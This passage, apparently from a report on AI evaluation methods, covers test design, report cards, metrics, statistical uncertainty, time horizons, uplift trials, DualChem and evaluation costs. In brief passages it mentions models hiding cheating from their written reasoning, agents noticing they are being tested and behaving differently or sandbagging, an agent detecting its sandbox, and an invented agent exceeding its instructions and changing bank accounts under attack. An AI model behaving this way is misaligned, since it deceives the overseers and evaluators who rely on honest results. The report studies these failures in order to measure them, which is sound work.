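The testers send their draft to the vendor, which has two complaints. The testers wrote that the agent's letters go out automatically, but a caseworker has to send them, so they correct the draft. The vendor also argues that the agent would find more of the urgent claims with a higher reasoning setting, which makes the model work longer on each answer. That may well be true, but the packet specified the lower setting, so the result stands. The vendor can submit the new set-up for another test.

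The vendor can also use the findings to improve its product, much as the AI Security Institute expects developers to strengthen their safeguards after feedback on particular attacks. The testers illustrate the agent's mistakes with invented claims and keep the claims used in the test secret so they can use them again.

The testbed has to decide how much control to give the developer over the report. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood informally that the staff were checking for confidential material, and reports that it did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR cautioned readers against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A sensible rule, agreed before the testbed accepts the model, would let developers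 correct facts and request the removal of secrets, while the testers keep control of the conclusions and print the developer's reply beside them.

Huang called the final product a *report card*. It would set out the testing method and the reasons for it, the results, the consequences for the people affected, possible malfunctions, the model's limitations, advice on monitoring, and any remaining concerns about fairness or transparency. For an agent, the card also needs to state the exact version and set-up. It should also list what the testers left out, because readers easily assume that a test covered whatever worries them. METR's example protocol (2024) does this well by naming dangers it would not catch, such as convincing deepfakes and the spread of stereotypes.

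The benefits agency receives this report:

| Item | Finding |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to let the agent sort new disability claims alone from 1 March |
| Advice | No. Let it suggest a queue, and have a caseworker check every claim for urgency. Remove its permission to edit bank details. |
| Agent | Release 2.3, with the model version of 14 October and medium reasoning. Safeguards on, except in the misuse test. |
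| Method | 900 past claims, which two caseworkers sorted afresh to avoid repeating old habits; 100 of these run ten times; 150 typed and handwritten pairs; 40 claims that need a person; 20 attempts to change a bank account |
| Results | Right queue: 822 of 900. Urgent claims found: 66 of 90. Same queue in all ten runs: 88 of 100. Passed to a person: 37 of 40. Bank account changed with safeguards off: 6 of 20. |
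| Effect on claimants | In 19 of 150 pairs, only the handwritten copy went to the missing-evidence queue. People who write by hand may wait longer. |
| Known faults | Overlooks urgency that appears only in an attachment. Sometimes opens notes that its instructions rule out. |
| Not tested | Whether claimants understand its letters; claims in other languages; claimants who try to trick it; whether busy caseworkers stop checking its suggestions; any later version |
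| Monitoring | Caseworkers should re-sort 50 random claims a week. Retest if the model, instructions or tools change. |
| Vendor's reply | A higher reasoning setting would find more urgent claims. The testers have not tried it. |

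## Choosing metrics and reading the scores

The benefits agency's agent found 66 of 90 urgent claims. This number is useful because the agency knows what counts as urgent, where the claims came from and how the testers set up the agent. A figure of "73% accuracy" in a vendor's brochure would come without those details.

### The parts of a metric

A metric needs six parts before anyone can sensibly base a decision on it.

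| Part | In the benefits test | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Named property | Recognising urgent claims | Readers take a score for sorting as a score for fairness |
| Population of tasks | Past disability claims to this agency | Someone applies the score to housing claims |
| Scoring rule | The agent's queue matches the one two caseworkers chose | An agent that copies old mistakes gets full marks |
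| Test conditions | Release 2.3, medium reasoning, safeguards on | Readers assume that a later version does equally well |
| Uncertainty | 73%, plausibly anywhere from 64% to 82% | A lucky score looks like a better agent |
| Threshold tied to a decision | Below 95%, a caseworker checks every claim | Officials pick the pass mark after seeing the score |

Few published metrics have all six. The AI Security Institute comes close when it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, has an 80% chance of completing a cyber task that takes an expert 16 minutes, provided the task resembles those in the institute's own set. The institute sets no threshold because it uses the figure to track progress, not to approve models. NIST plans to list the dataset, task, model, metric, scores and uncertainty for each AITE result, also without a threshold. That is reasonable for a leaderboard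 with many kinds of reader, but each reader then has to choose a pass mark, preferably before seeing the scores.

Evaluators can easily neglect to define which tasks a score is supposed to represent. When the evaluator METR changed its set of software tasks in January 2026, its estimates for the same models shifted, and METR (2026) acknowledged that it was now measuring a slightly different quantity. The change taught its staff how important that definition is.

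Tests for dangerous capabilities need to measure something more specific than "hacking skill". *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends naming the harmful outcome, the person who might cause it, the tools that person already has, and the obstacle that the model removes. The metric is then the change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise. For example, a utility could act on the finding that, with the model, a junior technician can break into a copy of the billing server in a day instead of a month. That finding meets the paper's standard, whereas "the model solved 30% of our hacking tasks" does not.

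### The eight properties in the Senate bill

The 2025 U.S. Senate bill would have a working group identify the measurement standards needed for AI, including standards for eight properties. The bill does not define these properties, so the measures below are based on one reasonable reading of them.

| Property in S. 1633 | A possible measure | How usable it is |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Share of tasks on which the agent succeeds every time | Usable, but needs repeated runs |
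| Performance | Success rate on the buyer's own work, with the buyer's set-up | Usable for that work |
| Capability | Best success rate after elicitation | Usable as a minimum, since testers may have missed a better method |
| Interpretability | None that testers agree on | Not usable yet |
| Security, including data leaks | Share of attacks that succeed; share of planted secrets that leak | Usable for known kinds of attack |
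| Privacy | How often an attacker can tell whether a record was in the training data | Usable if testers know what was in the data |
| Data bias | Difference in results between paired cases | Usable for the groups that testers think to compare |
| Bounds for applicability and use cases | Drop in score at a new site or with new users | Partly usable, because nobody can try every setting |

The bank-account test of the benefits agent shows the difference between performance and capability. The agent's refusals with the safeguards on reflect the system's performance, while the 6 successes in 20 runs after elicitation are evidence of the model's capability.

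Reliability may need more than one measure. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a proposal by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues for twelve reliability metrics covering consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. An agent can be consistent without being robust, for example if it gives the same wrong answer every time a form is handwritten.

Interpretability is how well people can understand why a model gave a particular answer. It is hard to score because there is no answer key. Two caseworkers can agree that a claim is urgent, but nobody can look up why the agent put it in the wrong queue. The agent's own explanation is not a reliable substitute, since models in the UK institute's cheating study often left the cheating out of their written reasoning.

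Researchers can test explanation methods in special cases. They might train a model to penalise handwriting, then see whether the method reveals that flaw. They could also check whether people predict the model's next answer better after reading an explanation. Such results help a testbed assess the method, but they don't justify giving a model seven out of ten for interpretability. A facility that has to report on all eight properties should leave the interpretability score blank and explain why.

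### Common or case-by-case metrics

NIST built AITE around common metrics, which make it easier to compare models and harder for a vendor to choose whichever test its product does best on.

Huang argued against any uniform structure for tests or metrics. AI models have very different uses, and the same fault can be serious in one and hardly matter in another. Overall accuracy is a fair summary of a program that sorts holiday photographs, but it doesn't show the benefits agent's main problem. The agent sorts 91% of all claims correctly but misses more than a quarter of the urgent ones.

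Her approach has drawbacks too. If two agencies design separate tests for similar agents, neither can learn much from the other's results. A team that chooses new metrics for each model can also start to favour the ones on which the model does well, perhaps without noticing.

The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Huang thought a uniform system would be ideal but might not be feasible in the near future. AITE uses the same metric for every model within a task, but the metric varies by task: squared error for quantum dots, an error rate for genomics and a weighted cost for public safety. NIST also accepts, on its general page about testing, that each characteristic needs its own set of measurements and that "context is crucial".

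A testbed can combine the two approaches by giving every model a small common core of tests and adding modules for each use. The core might measure success on a shared set of hidden tasks, consistency over repeated runs, and the share of standard attacks that succeed. The benefits agent would get a module with urgent claims and handwritten forms, while an agent for the water utility would get a simulated control room. If several agencies adopt the same module, the testbed can move it into the core.

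Developers will learn what the core contains and train for it, so it should stay small and its questions should change. The testbed should avoid averaging the core and module scores into a single grade. An average depends on how much weight each part gets, and a high score for sorting could offset missed emergencies.

### How far to trust a success rate

The agent found 73% of the urgent claims in this sample, and it would probably score a little differently on another 90. The *standard error* measures the typical size of that difference. For a success rate p over n independent tasks, it is

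√(p(1 − p) / n).

With p = 0.733 and n = 90, the standard error is about 4.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, which gives the range of 64% to 82% in the table. For all 900 claims, the score is 91.3% and the interval is about two points either way. Because n is under a square root, halving the uncertainty takes four times as many tasks.

The same formula can be used to compare scores. The newer version of Claude Mythos Preview solved the cyber range "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the older version. The standard errors are about 15 points for each version and 21 points for the difference between them, so the 30-point rise is less than one and a half standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

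Small differences between leading models need the same caution. In November 2026, OpenAI released MedChemBench, a 99-question test of reasoning in drug chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the available marks and GPT-6 Astra 83.3%, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI推出MedChemBench基准，评估AI辅助药物研发能力* (2026). If each question were simply right or wrong, the standard error would be 3.6 points, three times the gap between the two models. Comparing them question by question would be more precise, because both faced the same questions. GPT-5.6 Sol, at 58.2%, is well behind even without that comparison.

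The formula fails when a test produces no failures, because it then gives a standard error of zero. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% would still have about a 5% chance (0.99 to the power 300) of passing 300 independent trials in a row. 300 passes therefore can't comfortably rule out a failure rate just under 1%, which would mean about 40 mistakes a week for an agent that sorts 4,000 claims a week. After n trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, so ruling out a rate of one in a thousand would take about 3,000 such trials.

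The assumption that trials are independent often fails, because runs of the same task tend to turn out alike. If n is the total number of results, m is the number of runs per task and r is the correlation between those runs, the results are equivalent to roughly n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent trials. A tester who runs 30 tasks ten times each has 300 results, but with a correlation of 0.5 they are equivalent to only about 55 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 5%.

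Tasks can resemble one another too. Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed 228 METR tasks that belong to only 79 families, and reduced the weight of the larger families. The UK AI Security Institute deals with both problems by *resampling*. Its staff draw tasks at random from the results, draw runs within each task, and recalculate the score. They repeat this 1,000 times to see how much the score varies.

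### Repeated attempts

An agency usually needs an agent to succeed every time. If an agent has the same chance p of succeeding at every task, and the runs are independent, its chance of succeeding in all k runs of a task is p^k. With a 60% chance per run, it would succeed in all eight runs on only about 1.7% of tasks (0.6^8).

The real fall can be much smaller than the formula suggests. Hugging Face cites a result from τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, in which performance drops from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent must succeed in all eight runs. The formula overstates the fall because it assumes that all tasks are equally hard. Suppose the agent always succeeds on a quarter of the tasks and succeeds 47% of the time on the rest. Its average is still 60%, but it passes all eight runs on just over 25% of the tasks, nearly all of them from the easy quarter.

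METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives direct evidence of this pattern. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A buyer who can tell these kinds of task apart in advance can give the agent the ones it always gets right. Otherwise, a person has to check everything.

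A task that an agent always passes may also be faulty. In the original version of τ-bench, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. Running a do-nothing agent is an easy check on any new benchmark.

For misuse, repeated attempts increase the risk, since an attacker needs only one success. If the benefits agent changes a bank account in 30% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts works is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. A report on a dangerous ability should therefore include how many attempts an attacker could make before anyone noticed.

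### Time horizons

A percentage score depends on how hard the tasks are, so 60% on one benchmark can't be compared with 60% on another. METR's time horizon is meant to solve this by expressing a task's difficulty as the time a skilled person needs to complete it. The usual version is the *50% horizon*, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time.

METR pays professionals to attempt each task, typically about four times, and averages the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, it had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate. It then runs the agent six times on every task and fits a curve:

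ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t),

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, and a and b are numbers that make the curve fit the results. The 50% horizon is 2 to the power a/b. If a is 6, b is 1 and t is in minutes, the horizon is 64 minutes. The agent would succeed at a 128-minute task only 27% of the time, and the task length at which it reaches 80% is about 24 minutes. A buyer who needs dependable work should look at the 80% figure, though METR (2026) warns that the two horizons are not fully independent estimates. With only two numbers to fit, better results on the hardest tasks can flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon.

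The time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often take it to be how long an agent can work on its own. Agents that succeed are usually several times faster than people.

METR published its latest results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR had to add much longer tasks to measure this, because its previous set was unreliable above 16 hours.

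The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's earlier results while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 40 hours could be anything from 17 to 92 hours.

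Equal multiples of time aren't equal steps in difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They recommend publishing the whole curve alongside the horizon.

A long time horizon on tasks that a computer can score does not imply good judgement. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A testbed can use time horizons to predict when its tasks will become too easy, but they are too imprecise for deciding whether a particular model is safe to release.

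### Improvement over unaided people

Testers can directly measure how much a model helps amateurs do something dangerous. They give one group of people the model and another group only the internet, set both groups the same tasks, and subtract the second group's success rate from the first's. The difference is the *uplift*. The second group gets the internet because a real amateur would have it.

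Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices with and without a language model on several biology benchmarks. Those with a model had an advantage that often grew as they spent longer on a task, according to Scale AI, one of the organisations behind the study. The best models alone often beat the novices using models, which suggests that the novices didn't get all they could from the models.

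Results in a physical laboratory look different, since carrying out a procedure by hand is evidently harder than answering questions about it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted tasks that together model the steps of producing a virus from its genetic code. Only 5.2% of those with a language model completed the workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet.

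That trial is less reassuring than it first appears. If the groups were of equal size, the percentages correspond to about four and five people. The standard error of the difference is nearly 4 percentage points, so the data are compatible with the model roughly doubling the completion rate. The participants also used models from mid-2025. A facility planning such a trial now should make the tasks easier or score partial progress, so that more than a handful of people get far enough to be counted.

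### Safeguard failure rates

The *safeguard failure rate* is the share of harmful requests for which a model gives real help. It depends heavily on how testers classify ambiguous responses. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, sorts responses to requests for making dangerous compounds into five outcomes: a clean refusal, an answer, a partial disclosure before a refusal, a failure to identify the compound, and a mistaken identification. The benchmark calculates its clean-refusal rate from only the clean refusals and the answers, excluding the other three outcomes.

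Suppose a model receives 100 such requests. It refuses 60 cleanly, answers 15, reveals something useful before refusing another 15, and fails to recognise the compound or mistakes it for another in 10. The clean-refusal rate is 60 out of 75, or 80%, which suggests a 20% failure rate, but the model gave some help in 30 of the 100 cases. A report should print all five counts, because a reader who cares about partial disclosures can't recover them from the percentage.

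Testers also need to measure the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, because a model that refuses everything has a failure rate of zero but is useless to chemists. *CyberDualEval* (November 2026) examines both harmful answers and needless refusals in cybersecurity. It takes 430 tasks based on software flaws through three stages, from analysing the flaw to writing a working attack, and scores each response by how much it reduces the work left for an attacker. It found that current models don't distinguish well enough between low-risk and high-risk requests.

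People's experience is a useful check on these rates. In the biology study, nearly 90% of participants reported no meaningful barrier to getting sensitive information from the models. This share of people can be much higher than the share of requests that succeed, because participants could rephrase a request and try again.

### Setting a threshold

Suppose a testbed examines 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous. Its test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It raises 8 true alarms and 9 false ones, and misses 2 dangerous models. More than half of the flagged models are harmless, even though the test classifies 89 of the 100 correctly.

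The testbed can move the threshold. If it flags models at a lower score, it catches more of the dangerous ones and delays more of the harmless ones. The middle row below shows the original test, and the other two show what might happen at lower and higher thresholds.

| Score needed for a flag | True alarms | False alarms | Misses | Flagged models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 27 | 1 | 25% |
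| Medium | 8 | 9 | 2 | 47% |
| High | 5 | 2 | 5 | 71% |

The best threshold depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Moving from the medium threshold to the low one prevents one miss but adds 18 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 18 times as bad as a false alarm. Moving from medium to high avoids 7 false alarms but adds 3 misses, which is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about two and a third times as bad. For a model that might help someone attack a power grid, the low threshold seems right. A facility can limit the harm from false alarms by giving the 36 flagged models a slower, more careful second test before anyone delays a release.

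The likelihood that a flag is correct depends as much on the share of models that are dangerous as on the quality of the test. If only 1 model in 100 were dangerous, the medium threshold would flag about 10 harmless models for every 100 tested, and only about one flag in thirteen would be correct.

Nobody knows which models are dangerous, so a testbed has to estimate its error rates. It can train models with a hidden dangerous ability, mix them with harmless ones and count how many the test finds. If the test catches 8 of 10 planted models, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 95%. Planted models may also be easier to catch than other dangerous models. The error rates of the NSA's classified threshold are also hard to estimate, and outsiders can't see any estimates the agency has made.

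More testing is needed when a score is close to the pass mark. Before the benefits testers corrected their records, the agent appeared to have found 84 of 90 urgent claims, which gives a confidence interval of 88% to 98%. The agency's pass mark of 95% falls inside that interval, so the testers would have needed more claims to reach a verdict. The corrected interval is entirely below the pass mark, with an upper end of 82%, so further testing would be a waste of time.

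### When a good score is misleading

*Validity* is the degree to which a score measures the quality people are using it to judge. A large sample does not make a score valid. If a model has memorised the answers, running it on ten thousand questions will precisely measure its recall instead of the ability the test was meant to measure.

Training on test data is hard to rule out for any benchmark that relies on published material. OpenAI took the questions in MedChemBench from 117 papers and patents and acknowledges that models may have seen some of them. Many benchmarks also lack adequate hidden tests. Hugging Face cites a review in which 12 of 17 agent benchmarks failed the reviewers' standard for hidden tests, 7 because they had none.

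Sequestering the test data, as in AITE, is the main way to keep models from being trained on the questions. Testers can also write new questions in the same style and compare the scores. A model that scores 85% on the old questions and 65% on equally hard new ones has probably been trained on the old ones.

Keeping questions hidden doesn't stop a developer from training on similar tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had only 14 tasks in one important range of lengths, mostly in cybersecurity and machine learning, and that developers could pay companies for practice material of that kind. The model would get better at those tasks, but its time horizon would exaggerate its skill at everything else. The best defence is to vary the tasks and include some from fields that developers have little commercial reason to practise.

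Benchmarks also stop distinguishing strong models from stronger ones once nearly every model gets nearly every question right. Mythos Preview completed all six of the UK institute's longest narrow cyber tasks every time, so the institute could not say how much further its abilities extended. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that many biology tasks are no longer informative, while a harder group still distinguishes between models. Recent progress is concentrated in that harder group, which experts also think is the most relevant to real risks. An average over all the tasks would understate this progress.

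When models near full marks on parts of a benchmark, testers can retire the easy questions and report each part's score separately. On MedChemBench, GPT-6.2 Astra earned 95.4% of the marks for molecular structure but only about half for choosing compounds and predicting numerical properties. The structure questions will soon be useless for comparing the best models, while the others still leave plenty of room for improvement.

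A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Invented company names, empty calendars and suspiciously neat tasks can all reveal that it is being tested. The OpenClaw agent worked out that it was inside the UK institute's sandbox despite precautions, which shows how little information an agent needs. The problem is worst in tests of conduct, such as whether an agent obeys its limits. In tests of ability, a model might instead do badly on purpose.

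Testers can estimate how much an agent's behavior changes when it recognizes a test by running each task in an obviously artificial version and a realistic one. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 12 of 200 artificial runs and 30 of 200 realistic ones. The difference is 9 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about 3 to 15, so the artificial version understates how often the agent breaks the rule. A difference of zero would be harder to interpret, because the agent may have recognized both versions as tests. Testers can make the realistic version more convincing by basing it on records of actual use. They should also keep checking the agent after deployment.

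### DualChem

Most of these problems appear in DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that the company Scale AI released on 28 October 2026. It is the first benchmark from a research agreement that Scale signed in February 2025 with CAISSI, then called the AI Safety Institute. The government chose chemistry as the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

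The benchmark has 600 questions on laboratory work such as designing molecules and purifying compounds. All of them are *dual-use*, meaning that the same answer could help a legitimate chemist or someone making a weapon. Chemists wrote the questions and evaluators with doctoral-level expertise reviewed them. Sehwag (2026), in *Introducing DualChem*, reports results for more than 30 models:

- The models answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67%.
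- People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% without a model and 48% with one.
- Models often recognised that a question was dual-use and then answered it anyway.
- Their ratings of how serious the risk was matched the experts' ratings only weakly.

These are at least three separate metrics. Accuracy measures capability, the rise from 32% to 48% measures uplift, and the last two findings concern judgement about risk. A government that quoted only the 67% would be reporting how much chemistry the model knows and leaving out uplift and judgement about risk.

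The uplift of 16 points is large, but it applies to people who already have a chemistry degree. Sehwag told FedScoop that the team wanted to study how much a novice could gain, and the result may not carry over to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. A novice might gain more because they have more to learn, or less because they can't spot a wrong answer. The biology trial is also a reason not to assume that better answers on paper lead to success in the laboratory. The people with a model did worse than the best models alone, so a determined user who trusted the strongest model might have scored higher.

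Answering a dual-use question is less clearly a safeguard failure. Many of the people asking would be students or working chemists, and a model that refused them all would be of little use. Scale's more worrying finding is that the models didn't refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low. A model with good judgement would refuse more often in those cases, whatever its overall refusal rate.

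Scale withholds the data so that developers can't train on it, which makes the scores more credible, but the arrangement still depends on trust. If Scale tested closed models over the internet, their developers' servers received the questions. Scale also sells training data, and *How to game the METR plot* lists it among the companies that could sell practice tasks to developers. CAISSI could reduce the risk by keeping another set of questions that neither Scale nor any developer has seen.

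The announcement gives no margin of error for its averages. With 600 questions, a score of 67% has a standard error of about 2 points, so the benchmark can distinguish models 10 points apart but not 2 points apart. The precision of the uplift figure depends on the number of participants, so it needs its own margin of error.

DualChem also has no threshold. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. That is the right division of work, but it leaves CAISSI with the difficult job of deciding how much uplift, for which people and on which steps, would justify delaying a model. It should decide this before it sees the next model's score.

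## What an evaluation costs and how spending changes the result

Extra tasks, repeats and set-ups make a score more trustworthy, and each of them adds to the bill. The cost of a round of testing is roughly

cost = F + (M × T × R × S × p) + G + H,

where M models attempt T tasks R times each in S different set-ups, at a price of p per run. The table explains the other terms. Human baselines, the last of them, are the results of people who attempt the same tasks.

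| Term | What it pays for | What each new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| F, fixed costs | The environment, security, task writing and permanent staff | Little, until the tasks become too easy |
| M × T × R × S × p, runs | Tokens and rented machines | A complete new set of runs |
| G, expert grading | Specialists who mark answers that a script can't | A new set of answers to mark |
| H, human baselines | People's time on the tasks | Nothing, if the tasks stay the same |

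Suppose a testbed has fifty copies of the water utility's server, each with a hidden file. It runs each model ten times on every server, with safeguards on and then off, at $10 a run. That comes to 50 × 10 × 2 × $10, or $10,000 per model. If the environment and staff cost $300,000 and the human baselines $100,000, the first model costs $410,000 to test and the second only $10,000 more. After ten models the average is $50,000. A script checks for the file, so grading is free. (Only the $10 is realistic. It is about what UK AISI pays for a long cyber run.)

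Spreading costs this way helps less with a trial that measures uplift, because each new model needs new participants. If each of the 153 novices in the biology trial had spent 40 hours in the laboratory, at $100 an hour for pay, supervision and materials, the trial would have cost $612,000. Testers could reuse the results of the internet-only group only if the tasks, the laboratory and the kind of participants stayed much the same.

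### What runs cost

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a research project that tests agents from different developers under common conditions, has published an unusually full account of its costs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes 21,730 runs by nine models, including GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, on nine benchmarks. At the prices of 24 September 2025, the runs cost about $40,000, an average of $1.84 each.

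A particular run can cost far more or less than the average of $1.84. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, while Gemini 2.0 Flash cost 10 cents and 40 cents. An agent that read a million tokens and wrote 100,000 would have cost $22.50 with the first model and 14 cents with the second. The scaffold also affects the cost, because it determines how often the agent calls the model and how much text it sends each time. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found that the cost per task on one software benchmark ranged from 8 cents to $32. Running a single agent on the HAL benchmarks in the study cost a median of about $800.

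HAL mostly ran each task once, which reveals little about whether an agent would succeed again. In April 2026 the EvalEval Coalition, which works on evaluation methods, published an estimate on Hugging Face that eight runs per task would bring the total cost to about $320,000. By then HAL had paused testing new models to work on reliability. Even single runs are too expensive for complete coverage. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which analyses HAL's data as of October, counts 54 models, only nine of which have results on every benchmark.

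Spending more doesn't reliably raise the score. On a benchmark of web tasks, one agent in the coalition's survey cost $1,577 and succeeded 40% of the time, while another cost $171 and succeeded 42%. HAL's researchers found that a higher reasoning setting lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons. If a testbed reports scores without costs, a buyer may therefore choose the wrong product.

Grading an agent's work can cost more than running the agent. PaperBench asks an agent to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and a full evaluation of one agent costs about $9,500. Most of that goes on tokens, at $400 per paper for o1, an OpenAI model from late 2024. An AI judge then checks the work against 8,316 criteria, at $66 per paper. According to The Decoder's *AI struggles to match human researchers in paper replication test*, human graders would cost thousands of dollars per paper,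 which means tens of thousands for each agent. The AI judge matches human judgement with 83% accuracy. A stronger one reaches 84% but costs $830 per paper, or $16,600 for all 20. Testers would probably learn more by spending the difference on experts who re-mark a sample.

These figures all come from old models. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, published newer prices in October. Among the ten highest-scoring models on its index, the average cost per task ranged from $0.96 for GPT-6.1 Terra to $13.04 for Claude Fable 5.1. If HAL's 21,730 runs cost that much each, the total would be from $21,000 to $283,000. The tasks differ, so this conversion is rough, but it suggests that a budget based on HAL's average could be several times too small.

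A buyer facing such prices can choose a cheaper model. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 on the index at $1.27 per task, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at $10.04. But a safety tester who has to examine Claude Opus 5.5 must pay whatever its developer charges. Some developers cover the computing costs, as OpenAI does in its pilot with Transluce, but a testbed that depends on this support may have to stop testing when the developer stops paying.

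The fixed costs include a good deal of engineering. Setting up one benchmark could take a person-week before HAL's researchers built shared software that reduced the work to hours. After paying for the runs, they found that one of their scaffolds had leaked test data to the agents, and they had to discard the results. A new facility should budget for repeating some runs.

### Why agent tests are hard to shorten

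The obvious way to save money is to use fewer tasks, which works very well for fixed sets of questions. Researchers cut the computing needed for HELM, a large collection of language-model tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. Another team reduced a 14,000-question exam to 100 questions with an error of about 2%. A small, well-chosen set is enough to tell the models apart because most of the questions are redundant. Every good model gets the easy ones right, and a model that can answer one hard chemistry question can often answer the next.

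Agent benchmarks have fewer tasks to cut, since they usually contain only dozens or hundreds. Each task needs a long run, and repeating the run may give a different result. A task that distinguishes between agents built on one scaffold also may not distinguish between agents built on another.

Ndzomga's method keeps only the tasks with a past pass rate between 30% and 70%. If a share q of agents pass a task, the information it provides about their relative skill is proportional to q(1 − q), which is 0.25 when half of them pass, 0.21 when 30% do, and less than 0.05 when 95% do. The filter removes 44% to 70% of the tasks, which makes the test about 1.8 to 3.3 times shorter. (The EvalEval Coalition rounds this to 2 to 3.5 times.) The best selection method put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order, even for scaffolds that had not been used to choose the tasks.

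The shortened tests were much worse at predicting an agent's score on the full benchmark. This hardly matters for a leaderboard, which ranks agents, but the benefits agency required an agent to find 95% of urgent claims, and the best of five agents could still fall short of that.

The filter has a more serious flaw in tests for dangerous capabilities, because it discards tasks that almost no earlier agent could do. Those are the tasks on which safety testers most need to know about a success. A testbed could use the filter for routine comparisons but keep the hardest tasks in every safety test, even though most of those runs will fail.

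Tests that train models can hardly be shortened without changing what they measure. The Well, a set of 16 scientific datasets, evaluates a new model design by training it on each dataset with five different settings, for 12 hours each time. That makes 80 training runs and 960 hours on a high-end chip, or about $2,400. Stopping each run after an hour would be cheaper, but it would measure how quickly a design learns at first. PaperBench has a cheaper version that costs about $4,200, but it also changes what is measured, since the testers never execute the agent's code.

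Testers can also avoid paying for the same runs twice. The EvalEval Coalition wants evaluators to publish complete records in a common format so that the next team can start from them. It argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods of shortening tests combined. Facilities with hidden tests can't publish their records without revealing the questions, but they could share the records privately with one another, as the British and American institutes might do for models they both test.

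### How the compute budget changes the score

Limiting spending on each run also saves money, but it can change the result. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on Artificial Analysis's index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which costs ten times as much per task. In 2026, UK AISI investigated how much such limits distort tests of dangerous capabilities.

In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular published in March, UK AISI let agents use up to 50 million tokens per run, 20 times the limit it uses to track cyber progress. For about 8% of the tasks, agents succeeded only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At the average cost, five runs on each of the institute's 71 narrow cyber tasks would cost about $3,550 per model.

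The success rate rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled, so each further gain took more tokens than the last. If going from 10 million to 20 million tokens adds three percentage points, the next three points take another 20 million, and the three after that another 40 million.

A larger study followed in June. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. The models were three generations each from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. The team combined three simple techniques:

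- It raised the token limit to between 5 million and 30 million per run.
- When a run grew too long for the model to take in at once, a summary replaced the earlier steps.
- The model could submit up to 999 answers to a task. A second model ended the run if the answers became repetitive.

In half the runs, the agent learned after each submission whether it was right. In the other half, it learned only that the software had saved its answer. Testing the six models on 398 tasks, with five runs per task under each kind of feedback, took 23,880 runs. The table gives the average gain over the limits that other evaluators typically use.

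| Benchmark | Usual limit per run (tokens) | Limit in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
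| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

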